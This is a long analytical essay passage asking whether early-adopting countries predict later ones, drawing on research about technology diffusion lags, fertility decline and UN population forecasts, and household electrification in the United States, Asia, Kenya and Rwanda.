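Country rankings can stay stable while the gaps between countries change. Suppose three countries adopted steamships 20, 80 and 140 years after their invention, and mobile phones after 10, 14 and 18 years. The order is the same, but no fixed delay for each country fits both technologies, because the gap between one country and the next falls from 60 years to 4. A country that usually leads is therefore a sensible place to look for early adoption, but its usual lead over another country is a poor estimate of how long that country will take to follow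 next time.

A forecaster also can't look up the technology's share of the lag, because nobody knows it yet for a new technology. Similar technologies may give a rough estimate. The first few adopters add to that estimate, since a technology that reaches twenty countries within three years of launch is clearly spreading faster than electricity did. The leader alone is less informative, because its adoption doesn't show how far apart countries will be.

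### Is depth of use now converging?

According to Fink and colleagues, average depth of use in developing economies is 53 percent of the level in advanced ones. The true figure is probably lower, because their average covers all 1,275 usable estimates, including 347 for advanced economies, whose average matches the benchmark by construction. Without those 347, depth in developing economies is about 43 percent of the advanced level. The 47 percent that Comin and Mestieri reported has the same problem, and the same correction lowers it to about 36 percent.

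Fink and colleagues also report that the trend in developing economies' relative depth has reversed. Relative depth was 0.29 percent lower for each later year of invention among technologies invented before 1990, but about 1.2 percent higher for each year among those invented since. They conclude that digital technologies may be closing the historical gap. If so, leaders would become a better guide to how heavily followers eventually use a technology.

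The evidence for this reversal is weak. The only technologies in the later group are 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data for them measure how many people live within reach of a signal. Someone with 4G coverage may have no phone or be unable to afford much data. The figures for electricity or computers measure what people produce or own. Coverage also cannot exceed the whole population, so countries' coverage rates converge as they finish their networks, regardless of how much people use them. The average "depth" of 135 percent for 4G is best read as a sign that developing countries built networks quickly.

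Only 98 of the 251 network estimates (39 percent) passed the quality tests, and 15 of those 98 came from advanced economies. Year of invention explained about 5 percent of the variation in developing countries' depth for these technologies.

The picture is less hopeful for digital technologies whose use is better measured. Average depth across all countries, including advanced ones, was about 44 percent of the advanced level for the internet, 43 percent for mobile phones and 50 percent for personal computers. These gaps are not unusually wide by historical standards, but there is no sign that they have closed.

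Renewable energy offers better support for convergence. Depth, measured by electricity generated, averaged about 99 percent of the advanced level for wind power and 81 percent for solar. However, these figures cover only 32 countries for wind and 35 for solar, and a country without a sizable wind industry would not be included in the wind figure. Some technologies may well spread with only a small gap in depth, but there is no good evidence so far that recent ones generally do.

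### Do followers grow faster once they start?

Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, provide the widest evidence on how fast use grows after a technology arrives. Their Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset contains 5,990 national series for 130 technologies. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and kept 1,750 that fitted well. Among these, use typically took 27.5 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling.

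Newer technologies spread much faster. On the fitted trend, that climb took 44 years for the oldest technology in the data, first sold in 1743, but about 7 years for the newest, from 2011. Small, cheap, simple and short-lived products also spread faster than large and complex ones. Products that replaced an existing technology spread more slowly than those that did not.

Country traits mattered less. Growth was somewhat faster in richer countries and in those with more capable governments, but government capacity explained only 2 percent of the differences in speed. Research spending and public attitudes to technology had no significant effect. The combinations of technology and country traits that Greene and colleagues tried explained at most 32 percent of the differences in speed.

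Greene and colleagues did not directly test the common finding that late starters grow faster, although the faster growth of richer countries appears to contradict it. They dated each technology from the year it first went on sale anywhere, and their comparison of rich and poor countries mixes many different products. A direct test would have to follow one technology and compare countries by when each one started, as the consumer-goods studies behind the finding did.

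A follower can catch up without growing faster than the leader did. If it follows the same curve some years later, the gap still closes, because the leader slows down near its ceiling while the follower is on the steep part. Comin and Hobijn found that gaps among the 23 industrial economies closed by about 10 percent a year before 1945 and 13.7 percent a year afterwards. That increase could have happened without any change in how followers compare with leaders, because gaps close sooner if newer technologies have steeper curves in every country.

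Where followers grow faster, they may also level off at lower adoption, as with cars in Britain and Japan. Part of this pattern comes from how researchers measure speed. They time the climb from 10 to 90 percent of each country's own ceiling. A country that levels off at 30 percent adoption and makes the climb in 10 years therefore counts as twice as fast as one that levels off at 90 percent and takes 20, even though the first adds 2.4 percentage points a year during the climb and the second adds 3.6. A forecaster who assumes that followers climb faster but reach the leader's ceiling would predict 7.2 points a year for the first country, three times its actual growth.

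## Did Europe's falling birth rates predict those of the rest of the world?

Birth rates fell in nearly every country, as Europe's history suggested they would. That history was a much poorer guide to how fast they would fall, and a still poorer guide to where they would stop. Demographers have based forecasts on it for about eighty years, and some countries' birth records go back centuries, so birth rates provide an unusually long test of whether later countries follow the same path as earlier ones.

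The demographic transition is a country's shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Deaths usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until births fall too. The usual measure of births is the total fertility rate, or fertility for short, which is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if, at each age, she had them at the current rate for women of that age. A rate of about 2.1, called replacement level, keeps a population steady in the long run if few children die and nobody migrates.

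Having fewer children is a change in behaviour, so it is only partly analogous to adopting a technology. Contraceptives make the change easier, and when fewer children die, parents need fewer births to raise the family they want. But many European couples were already limiting births in the nineteenth century, mainly by withdrawal and abstinence. Fertility also has no fixed end point, as telephone ownership does when every household has one. How far it falls depends on people's decisions, and it can rise again.

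### The search for an economic threshold

The demographer Frank Notestein gave the classic account of the demographic transition in *Population: The Long View* (1945). He argued that better food, sanitation and medicine lowered death rates fairly quickly, while religion, custom and the family economy kept birth rates high for longer. City life and industrial work eventually weakened those influences, because children cost more to raise and contributed less work. Notestein expected the rest of the world to go through the same change as it modernised. A forecaster who accepted this needed to know how urban, educated or rich a country had to be before its birth rate began to fall.

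The Princeton European Fertility Project searched the records of hundreds of European provinces for that threshold and found none, according to its summary volume, Coale and Watkins's *The Decline of Fertility in Europe* (1986). England and Hungary both began sustained fertility declines around 1890, although England was highly industrial and Hungary mostly agricultural. France's decline had started about a century earlier, when the country was largely rural. Provinces that shared a language or culture tended to start at about the same time, even where their economies differed.

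Some economists think the project dismissed economic causes too readily. In *Regions and Time in the European Fertility Transition*, Brown and Guinnane (2007) argued that the provinces were too large and internally varied, and the statistical methods too weak, to detect such causes reliably. Their criticism means that income and schooling may still have mattered, but it does not revive the idea of a single threshold that a forecaster could apply to other countries.

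### When other countries followed, and how fast

Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2024), in *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space*, extended the search to 186 countries. They used the crude birth rate (births a year per 1,000 people) because its records go back further than those for total fertility. They dated the start and end of each country's decline by fitting a flat line, then a straight decline, then another flat line to its birth rates. Chad was the only country where they could not detect a start, though its birth rate had been falling slowly for 25 years. Europe's decline was therefore an excellent guide to whether birth rates would fall elsewhere.

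The next table groups countries by when their birth rates began to fall, using the updated estimates in *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026). Income is in 2011 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

| Decline began | Births per 1,000 people at the start | Average income per person at the start | Average length of completed declines |
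|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1870 | 42 | $1,760 | over 150 years |
| 1870–1900 | 37 | $2,923 | 90 years |
| 1900–1930 | 36 | $1,910 | 85 years |
| 1930–1960 | 40 | $2,871 | 50 years |
| 1960–1990 | 45 | $2,844 | 35 years |
| After 1990 | 47 | $1,371 | about 10 years |

The last column exaggerates how much faster later declines have been. A decline that began in 1995 can be complete only if it was quick, so the slow ones are missing from the average. The yearly fall in the birth rate avoids this problem because it can be measured before a decline is complete. In the estimates by Delventhal and colleagues, the average fall was 0.19 births per 1,000 people a year for declines that began before 1870, 0.32 for those that began between 1870 and 1930, about 0.54 for those that began between 1930 and 1990, and 0.50 for the 11 countries that started after 1990. Birth rates did fall faster in later countries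 than in the European pioneers, but most of the acceleration had happened by the middle of the twentieth century.

Using Britain's falling birth rate to forecast Brazil's would have given the right length for the decline but a large underestimate of how much the rate fell each year. Britain's rate fell from 1884 to 1939 and Brazil's from 1956 to 2010, so both declines lasted about 55 years. But Brazil's rate started much higher and dropped by about 31 points, compared with 20 in Britain. Europeans had long married late, and many never married, which had kept their birth rates fairly low before they began to fall.

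Countries where births began to fall later differed much more in income at that point than the early ones did. The standard deviation of income was about a quarter of the mean among countries that started before 1870, but 1.6 times the mean among those that started between 1960 and 1990, some of which were very poor and others already fairly rich. The averages in the income column are therefore weak evidence for an income threshold, even though they stay between roughly $1,800 and $2,900 before 1990.

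Earlier declines in other countries were a better predictor than income of when a country's birth rate would start to fall. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner modelled the chance that a country's decline would begin in a given year. Their measure of fit is zero for a model that gives every country the same chance every year. It was 0.08 with income alone, and adding the number of countries that had already started raised it to 0.36. Nearby countries with similar languages had the strongest influence, and including this effect raised the fit to 0.40. Countries that were only nearby, or only similar in language, had almost no extra influence.

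These results fit the Princeton project's account of small families spreading between culturally similar places. They do not prove that people copied their neighbours, because neighbouring countries also share health campaigns, school reforms and religious institutions, and because the contraceptive pill spread during the same decades in which birth rates began to fall in more countries. The model was also fitted to dates that were already known, so it does not show that anyone could have forecast them.

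It is also unclear which country to treat as the leader. A version of the model that used only distance and language difference from Great Britain fitted slightly better, at 0.41. But fertility fell in France long before it fell in Britain, and the economists Spolaore and Wacziarg have linked the start of the decline within Europe to linguistic distance from France.

### How the United Nations uses countries further along

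The United Nations publishes the most widely used population forecasts, and since July 2014 it has officially attached probabilities to them for every country, according to Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, describe the method. It divides each country's history into high fertility before the transition, the decline itself, and a period of recovery afterwards. During the decline, the model forecasts fertility five years ahead as

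f(t+1) = f(t) − r(f(t)) + error

Here f(t) is fertility now and r is the expected fall over the next five years. That fall is small when fertility is very high, largest about halfway through the decline, and small again near its end. The forecast for a country with four children per woman therefore draws on what happened in other countries when they had four, whether in 1960 or 1990, and doesn't require guessing a fixed delay behind a leader. Each country has its own curve, which hierarchical estimation keeps close to the worldwide pattern when the country has little data.

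In the version that the UN adopted for its 2010 edition, a different equation takes over after the decline:

f(t+1) = 2.1 + 0.89 × (f(t) − 2.1) + error

Each five-year step closes 11 percent of the gap between current fertility and 2.1. Ignoring random error, a country with 1.2 children per woman would have 1.3 after five years and about 1.8 after fifty. The model simulates thousands of such paths for each country, and their spread gives the forecast's range.

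Raftery and colleagues estimated the 0.89 from data but chose the 2.1 themselves. The data came from 19 European countries, the United States and Singapore. Each country was included only after its fertility had risen for two five-year periods in a row while below two children per woman. The equation was therefore based only on countries where fertility had already recovered and left out those where it had fallen and stayed low, which is a clear case of selection bias.

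### How the forecasts turned out

The UN's projections of world population have been fairly accurate over several decades. In 1958 it projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000, and the actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by the US National Research Council, attributed this kind of accuracy partly to errors for different countries that cancel out in the world total.

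In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) tested the UN's model using only the data available in 1995, 2000 or 2006. They compared its forecasts with actual fertility over the following fifteen years in 144 countries and territories. On average, the forecasts were too high by 0.08 children per woman where fertility started below 1.5, and too low by 0.09 where it started at replacement level or above. These errors partly cancel, so a world average would hide much of both. The typical country's forecast was off by 0.17, or about 9 percent.

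Using other countries' experience improved these forecasts. Extending each country's own recent trend gave a typical error of 12.6 percent, while a simple linear model that pooled all the countries' histories gave 9.7 percent. Ciganda and colleagues also trained a small neural network on twelve-year stretches of fertility data, without country names or economic information, and it did about as well as the UN's model. When they replaced each country's twelve-year history with a flat line at its latest value, the network's forecasts became only about 2 percent worse by their scoring rule. Its accuracy therefore depended mostly on the current level of fertility and what had happened in other countries from that level.

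Individual countries could still differ greatly from the usual pattern. Iranian women had more than six children on average in the early 1980s and about two by the early 2000s, a change that took most European countries several generations. The government favoured large families after the 1979 revolution but backed a national family planning programme from 1989. Europe's history gave no reason to expect such a rapid fall, especially in a religious state that had recently encouraged births.

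In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, fertility fell more slowly than expected. Kenyan fertility dropped from about eight children per woman in the late 1970s to under five in 1998, then stayed near that level in surveys over the next decade. Such stalls probably help explain why all the models in the hindcasts predicted larger declines, on average, than occurred in countries at or above replacement level. Some of the stalls may come from poor data. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner warn that African fertility statistics are limited, and that recent surveys suggest fertility in some countries is lower than the published figures.

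Poor data also limit how exactly anyone can score the forecasts. Most countries lack long, reliable birth registers and depend on surveys and censuses, which contain errors. When Liu and Raftery (2018) added this uncertainty to the UN's model in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, the forecast ranges widened for the countries that relied most on surveys.

Forecasts for the distant future have been less stable than the record for 2000 might suggest. The 2010 edition of the UN's *World Population Prospects*, which assumed a slower fertility decline in Africa than earlier editions had, projected 10 billion people in 2100. By 2017 the figure was 11.2 billion, according to The Week's *The great baby bust*. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion in 2100. It gives an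 80 percent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier, and attributes the change to unexpectedly fast fertility declines in some of the most populous countries.

### Where does fertility stop falling?

The most serious errors have been about what happens after fertility has fallen. In its 2008 edition, the UN assumed that fertility would stop falling when it reached 1.85 children per woman, and that it would slowly rise again in countries already below that level. Two years later, the UN adopted a model in which fertility recovers towards 2.1.

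Basten, Coleman and Gu objected in 2012 that this assumption rested mostly on European experience and did not suit South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore or Taiwan. Statistical agencies there projected lower fertility than the UN did, and surveys showed little desire for more children. Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism but tested a version of the model in which each country had its own long-run fertility level. The results barely changed for most countries, but Singapore's long-run level dropped from 2.1 to 1.5 children per woman.

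Singapore's fertility fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). This does not strictly refute the model, because its 1.5 was a level for the distant future. But Singapore was one of the 21 countries whose recoveries were used as evidence, and its recovery did not last.

South Korea fell further still, from 1.23 children per woman in 2010 to 0.72 in 2023. According to *Why has the number of births declined everywhere, all at once?*, which credits the journalist John Burn-Murdoch, UN demographers had expected 350,000 births there in 2023, but only 230,000 babies were born. Fertility has since risen two years in a row, to around 0.8, which is still far below any rate in the European record that the UN used to estimate its recovery phase.

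In 2006, Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea all had fertility below 1.2 children per woman. The neural network and the UN's model both predicted increases, but fertility fell in all four. Ciganda and colleagues point out that people in these places were marrying later or not at all, as in much of Europe, but seldom lived together or had children outside marriage. Fertility figures alone could not show that difference.

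### Could anyone have forecast the leaders?

European fertility was rising when the UN added a recovery phase to its projections. Rates had fallen below 1.3 children per woman in much of southern, central and eastern Europe during the 1990s, then increased in most of those countries over the next decade. The Nordic countries and France were close to two. It was reasonable to think that fertility in rich countries might settle somewhat below replacement level. UN estimates collected by Fernández-Villaverde and Guner show that fertility has since fallen in the Nordic countries and France as well.

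| Country | Fertility in 2010 | Fertility in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2.02 | 1.64 |
| Sweden | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Norway | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Finland | 1.86 | 1.28 |
| Chile | 1.84 | 1.17 |
| China | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| South Korea | 1.23 | 0.72 |

Sweden's fertility rate in 2010 was a poor guide to Sweden's own future as well as China's. Reversals were common elsewhere too. In the data that Ciganda and colleagues assembled, fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman in 55 countries and territories by 2006. It later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point in 40 of them, but has since dropped back below 1.5 in 32 of those 40.

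Part of the European recovery came from how the total fertility rate is measured. When women postpone having children, fewer births occur in those years, even if each woman eventually has as many children as her mother did. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year each year. The total fertility rate will then be about 1.8, and it will return to 2 when the age stops rising. A forecaster who mistook that increase for a growing desire for children would wrongly expect the rate to rise past 2.

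Researchers can avoid this problem by counting how many children women born in the same years have had by the end of their childbearing lives. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where this number had become low, it had not rebounded, so there was no recovery for other countries to repeat. They also found that policies to encourage births can have large effects on the annual rate while hardly changing how many children women have over their lives. But researchers must wait for these counts, and the one for women born in 1990 will not be available until the 2030s.

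The UN still projects some recovery in fertility, though a smaller one than before. For countries whose populations have already peaked, its latest projections assume that fertility will gradually rise to an average of 1.4 by 2100. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* quotes the UN's justification, which is continued progress towards gender equality and better opportunities for young people and families. In the same piece, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde responds that the rebound "does not make a lot of sense". Fertility has fallen sharply in the Nordic countries even though they are among the most equal in the world, which counts against the UN's argument.

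Competing forecasts differ mainly over how common very low fertility will become. Ciganda and colleagues compared 130 countries and territories, 44 of which had fertility below 1.5 births per woman in 2023. The UN's projections put that number at 42 in 2038, compared with 58 for the neural network and 57 for the Global Burden of Disease project, which bases its forecasts on women's education, access to contraception, child mortality and population density. The UN model's record supports the higher numbers. In tests on past data, countries that started with fertility between 1.5 and 2.1 ended up below the model's 80 percent range almost twice as often as they should have.

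In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that world fertility has probably just fallen below replacement level, which they put at about 2.2 births per woman to allow for higher mortality in poor countries. They expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some three decades before the UN's date. Aris reports that in recent data for 37 countries, they found 9.3 percent fewer births than the UN had projected. That shortfall suggests the UN's starting figures may be too high, but data from 37 countries can't settle what will happen over the next thirty years. The two economists also acknowledge, in *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, that the estimated fall below replacement is within the margin of error.

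Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also separated the part of fertility change that countries share from the part specific to each, using data for 236 countries and territories since 1950. The shared part has declined since peaking in 1978, but they find that the country-specific trends now drive fertility down. Of those trends, 219 point downwards and none has levelled off. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that fertility in an average country will fall, but could not tell how far.

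Many countries where birth rates fell later now have lower fertility than the countries where they fell first. Mexican women had about seven children on average in 1970 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, notes that fertility is now lower in Thailand than in Europe, and lower in Mexico City than in Tokyo. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that they do not know whether fertility will recover. Their best guesses, as Sawyer (2026) quotes them, are about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe. If those guesses are right, some of the countries where birth rates fell first will have higher fertility than many that followed.

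## Did the first electrified countries predict electricity use elsewhere?

The countries that electrified first were a good guide to whether others would want electricity in every home and, in much of Asia, to how far it would spread. They didn't predict well how much electricity new customers would use. Household electrification is a cleaner test than fertility because the share of households connected can't pass 100 percent and statisticians can count connections. But a connection shows only that a household can use electricity, and some connected households use very little.

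### From cities to farms

The first central power station in the United States opened in 1882. According to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017), the share of non-farm households with electricity rose from 5 to 85 percent between 1900 and 1930, but fewer than 10 percent of farms had it by 1930. The main obstacle to electrifying farms was the cost of the lines. A trade journal estimated in 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city, but an average of only three in rural areas.

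The United States was a follower in farm electrification. The USDA (1945) put the share of American farms with electricity in 1935 at 10.9 percent, compared with 85 percent in Denmark, 90 in Germany, 95 in France and nearly all in Holland. NRECA, the association of American rural electric cooperatives, puts Japan at 90 percent. American power companies thought American farmers had less use for electricity. According to the Rural Electrification Administration's *Rural Lines—USA*, an industry committee reported that "very few farms requiring electricity for major farm operations" lacked it, at a time when 89 percent of farms had no supply.

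The US federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935. The agency made long-term, low-interest loans, mostly to cooperatives that farmers formed and owned. Its engineers reduced the number of poles per mile from about 30 to 18, and the cost of a mile of line fell from at least $1,500 to less than $825 by 1939. Other federal programmes helped households buy appliances on credit. The share of farms with electricity reached 41.9 percent at the start of 1944 and nearly 100 percent by 1960.

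Public lending does not explain all of this growth. The number of farms with electricity almost tripled between 1925 and 1930, before the agency existed. By mid-1944 its borrowers served about 889,000 farms, roughly half the number that had gained electricity since 1935. Private companies also built lines, sometimes to keep a new cooperative out of the best territory. A forecaster in 1935 using Holland as a guide would have correctly predicted how widely American farms would eventually be electrified, even though they were much farther apart than Dutch farms. But the forecaster could not have predicted from Holland's history when federal lending would start.

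### Fast and slow followers

China began electrifying its countryside on a large scale in the 1950s. Well over 90 percent of its people had electricity by 2000, and the government announced the last connections in 2015. In Viet Nam, the share of rural households with electricity rose from a few percent in the mid-1970s to about 95 percent by 2009. Access has grown more slowly in Africa. According to SEforALL's *Tracking SDG7* (2026), 45 percent of Africans had electricity in 2010 and 62 percent did in 2024, a rise of about 1.2 percentage points a year.

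Some African countries have been much faster. In Rwanda, the share of households with electricity rose from 6 percent in 2009 to 54 percent in 2023, according to *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection* (Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2025). That is 3.4 percentage points a year, the same pace as on American farms between 1935 and 1944. South Sudan, Chad and Malawi have the lowest shares in the world, and the number of people without electricity there rose between 2023 and 2024.

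In sub-Saharan Africa, 83 percent of urban residents have electricity, compared with 33 percent of rural residents. Cities were also ahead of the countryside in the United States, so there was good reason to expect this gap. American farms caught up within three decades, but that was not good reason to expect rural Africa to do the same.

Population growth also makes Africa's position different from that of the rural United States in the 1930s. SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* (2026) reports that Africa has connected 453 million people since 2010, yet the number without electricity fell only from 591 million to 581 million. The number of US farms fell from about 6.8 million in 1935 to 6.1 million in 1940, so the share with electricity would have risen somewhat even if farms had been connected more slowly.

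### A forecast for 2030

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and Poverty* (2002) estimated that 1.6 billion people had no electricity and forecast that 1.4 billion would still have none in 30 years, "in the absence of radical new policies". According to Rediff, the agency expected 75 million people to gain electricity each year, which would reduce the share of the world's population without it from 27 to 18 percent.

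The IEA's forecast was far too pessimistic. By 2010 the number of people without electricity was 1.14 billion, according to SEforALL, already below the IEA's forecast for 2030. The number was 655 million in 2024, and SEforALL projects 644 million for 2030, less than half of what the IEA expected. SEforALL's projection extends each country's average change between 2021 and 2024 in a straight line. It may also be too pessimistic, because those years include 2022, the only year since 2010 in which the world total rose.

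The forecast was wrong because the IEA underestimated how many people would gain electricity. It expected the number with access to grow by 75 million a year, but that number has grown by roughly 125 million a year since 2000. Population growth did not cause the error, since the IEA assumed about 8 billion people in 2030 and the world passed that figure in 2022.

Most of the unexpected progress was in Asia. Oil & Gas Journal's *Energy forum* (2002) reported that the IEA's chief economist, Fatih Birol, counted 580 million people without electricity in South Asia, mainly in India, and 500 million in sub-Saharan Africa. By 2024, all of Asia had only 54 million people without electricity. According to the World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026), sub-Saharan Africa had over 560 million, more than when the IEA made its forecast.

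The history of earlier countries gave the IEA a reason to expect government electrification programmes. American farms gained electricity fastest after the government began lending, and China's countryside also relied on the state. India began a national rural electrification programme in 2005 and a drive to connect every remaining household in 2017. The IEA could defend its forecast by saying that policies changed, but a forecast that holds policy constant leaves out the usual way of reaching households that are unprofitable to serve.

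The IEA still kept forecasting on that basis. A later outlook, described in The Irish Times' *IEA predicts 1.3bn without power*, lowered the forecast for 2030 to 1.3 billion people without electricity if existing policies did not change. Another, reported by Renewable Energy Magazine, lowered it to 1.0 billion if there were no significant new policies. Each revision reflected some of the progress already made, but the IEA underestimated how much more would follow.

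A change in the definition of access may explain a small part of the error. Under the current definition, a household has access if it gets at least 3 watts of power for four hours a day, enough for a lamp and a phone charger. That includes households with small solar kits, which the 2002 figures probably left out. The change can't explain much of the error, because India relied mainly on the grid.

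### How much electricity do the new customers use?

The gap in electricity use per person is much wider than the gap in access. Kenya used roughly 200 kilowatt-hours per person a year in the late 2010s, including industry (Taneja 2018, *If You Build It, Will They Consume?*). The United States used about 12,000. The next table compares electricity use in homes with a grid connection.

| Households with a grid connection | Average use per household, kilowatt-hours a year |
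|---|---|
| Rural Rwanda, 2022 | 97 |
| Rural western Kenya, newly connected, 2017 | 130 |
| Rural western Kenya, connected before 2014, 2017 | 840 |
| Nairobi, late 2010s | 2,280 |
| United States, mid-twentieth century | 3,854 |

Lewis and Severnini used the American figure in their study of the grid's expansion between 1930 and 1960, so the Rwandan households were far behind even mid-twentieth-century America. Comparing kilowatt-hours exaggerates the difference somewhat, because an LED bulb gives the same light as a filament bulb for less than a fifth of the electricity. But efficient bulbs explain only a small part of the difference, since just 23 percent of the connected Rwandan households owned any electrical appliance besides lamps, phones and radios.

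### The Kenyan experiment

Low use could mean that the wrong households had connections, or that those households needed more time. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, tested what happens when ordinary rural households get the chance to connect. They worked in 150 communities in western Kenya where the government had already installed a transformer, which supplies power at household voltage. Nearly 95 percent of households there still had no connection, although they lived within 600 metres of a transformer.

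The researchers chose 2,289 of these households. They randomly picked 75 communities and gave households there eight weeks to accept a connection at a reduced price, also set at random for each community. Households in the other 75 communities could connect at the usual price of $398. Most people in the region earned less than $1,000 a year.

| Price of a connection | Share of households that accepted |
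|---|---|
| Free | Nearly all |
| $171 | 23.7% |
| $284 | 7.1% |
| $398 | 1.3% |

The Kenyan government had planned a national programme offering electricity connections for $171. Taneja notes that take-up at about that price was roughly a third of the government's forecast. The comparison is not exact, since the forecast covered the whole rural population and did not say how much time people would have to raise the money. Lee and colleagues had also overestimated take-up.

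Supplying a connection cost $1,226 on average. Lee and colleagues estimated that this would fall to $739 if everyone in a community connected at once, because neighbours share poles and wires. Judging by their decisions, households valued a connection at only about $147 on average.

Lack of ready cash was part of the problem. Asked hypothetically about a price of $171, 58 percent of households said they would accept, but only 27 percent said they would if they had to pay within six weeks. That is close to the share that actually paid. Poor service may also have reduced demand. New customers waited about six months for power, and almost a fifth of the transformers had a long blackout, averaging four months.

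Even households that got free connections used little electricity. In surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection, Lee and colleagues found no detectable improvement in assets, consumption, health or children's test scores, though people with electricity reported greater satisfaction with life. The researchers calculated that connecting everyone could be worth its cost only if incomes grew steadily, credit was easy to get, service was reliable and contractors stopped overcharging.

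American farm households had valued electricity far more. Lewis and Severnini estimate that the average household would have paid 24 percent of a year's income for access, and that the benefits exceeded the costs even with fewer than four farms per mile of line. They attribute this partly to credit, which let nearly all households buy appliances. The American experience was therefore a poor guide to what an electricity line alone would do for people who could afford few appliances.

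### Why later customers use less

Kenya's existing customers were also a misleading guide to how much electricity new ones would use. Taneja found that the average residential customer used only 30 percent as much electricity as the average customer had in 2009. An average can fall that far without any existing customer using less. If a utility's first million customers use 100 kilowatt-hours a month and the next four million use 15, the average falls from 100 to 32. Richer, urban households tend to connect first, so their average use overstates what everyone else will use.

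Multiplying the new number of customers by the 2009 average would have produced a forecast more than three times the actual household demand. The gap would not have closed much with time, because new customers' use grew quickly at first and then levelled off, and those who connected more recently levelled off sooner and at a lower amount. The Center for Global Development, which had commissioned Taneja's paper, called the results a reality check on its earlier enthusiasm.

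The government also planned for far more power than Kenya needed. In 2013, when the country had about 1,600 megawatts of generating capacity, the government promised to add 5,000 more within 40 months. This was an election promise, so it may reflect politics more than forecasting. The government later dropped the target, but some of the projects survived, including plans for a 1,000-megawatt coal plant. Taneja warned that unneeded plants would raise the price of electricity for everyone.

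American planners had made the opposite mistake. In a trial at Red Wing, Minnesota, in the 1920s, farms used 50 percent more electricity than predicted. But the trial gave these farms free appliances and farm machines, so their electricity use was a poor guide to how much other farms would use if they had to buy their own.

Some advocates of electrification think it is too early to judge its effects in Africa by short studies. In *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, Auth argues that the long-run gains in the United States can show a lot about what to expect elsewhere, but concedes that the cases are not directly comparable. The American gains were slow to appear in full. Lewis and Severnini found that by 2000, rural counties that got electricity early had 15 percent more people than similar counties that got it late.

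The longest African test of this argument so far comes from Rwanda, where Masselus and colleagues returned to 41 communities up to ten years after the grid arrived. The average connected household used 8.1 kilowatt-hours a month, and utility records showed no growth over time, even among the heaviest users. Price was not the main obstacle, since earlier research found that cutting the tariff by almost half raised consumption among the smallest users by little more than 10 percent. Ten years is much shorter than the period over which the American counties grew, but the steady rise in use that many investment plans assume should have begun by then.

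### Is home solar a leap or a lower tier?

A household can now get electricity from its own solar panel and battery without waiting for the grid. By 2018 Kenya probably had more than half a million of these systems, which added about 5 percentage points to the share of households with electricity. Supporters see this as leapfrogging the grid. Masselus and colleagues calculate that home solar could cover most of what the rural households they studied now use grid power for, at very low cost. Taneja recommends home solar for customers who are likely to use little electricity, because connecting them to the grid can cost the utility far more than they will ever pay.

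Critics answer that small systems limit what people can do later. In 2018 the Kenyan company M-KOPA sold a kit with an 8-watt panel, lights, a phone charger and a radio for $205, and a version with a television for $515. Even with five hours of strong sun a day, an 8-watt panel produces about 1.2 kilowatt-hours a month, less than a third of what the median connected household in the Rwandan study used. Refrigerators, welding equipment and milling machines need much larger batteries. Electricity from these kits cost about 15 times as much per unit as grid power, though panels and batteries have become much cheaper since.

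Customers' choices in Kenya fit the idea of solar as a lower tier better than the idea of leapfrogging. About a third of M-KOPA's customers also had a grid connection, and roughly 95 percent lived within reach of the grid. Many seem to have used solar as a backup for an unreliable supply or as a substitute for a connection they could not afford. Not everyone without the grid turned to solar, either. In the Kenyan experiment's unsubsidized communities, only 14 percent of households had a home system by the follow-up surveys, even though companies sold them on credit. Still, the lower tier may be enough for years for a family that wants only light, a radio and a charged phone.

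### Which of the five questions did the leaders answer?

Earlier countries correctly showed that others would adopt electricity. Nearly every Kenyan household accepted a connection when it was free, and governments at all income levels have made universal access a goal. The early countries were much less useful for predicting when adoption would start. The estimates described earlier put the start about 52 years later in late countries than in early ones. Speed also varied too much to predict from any one early country. Rwanda electrified about as fast as American farms had, but its neighbours were often slower.

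The first electrified countries correctly predicted the eventual level of access in most of Asia, where fewer than 2 percent of people now lack electricity. Africa could still reach that level, but building lines will not be enough. In the Rwandan communities, only 51 percent of households had connected by 2022. Even among households beside the lines, which could connect for $93, the share was 82 percent and had hardly risen since 2015. The remaining households will probably need cheaper connections or higher incomes.

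The first electrified countries most clearly failed to predict how much electricity people elsewhere would use once connected. The appliances that people in a newly connected village can afford are a better guide to how much electricity it will need than the amount American farms used.

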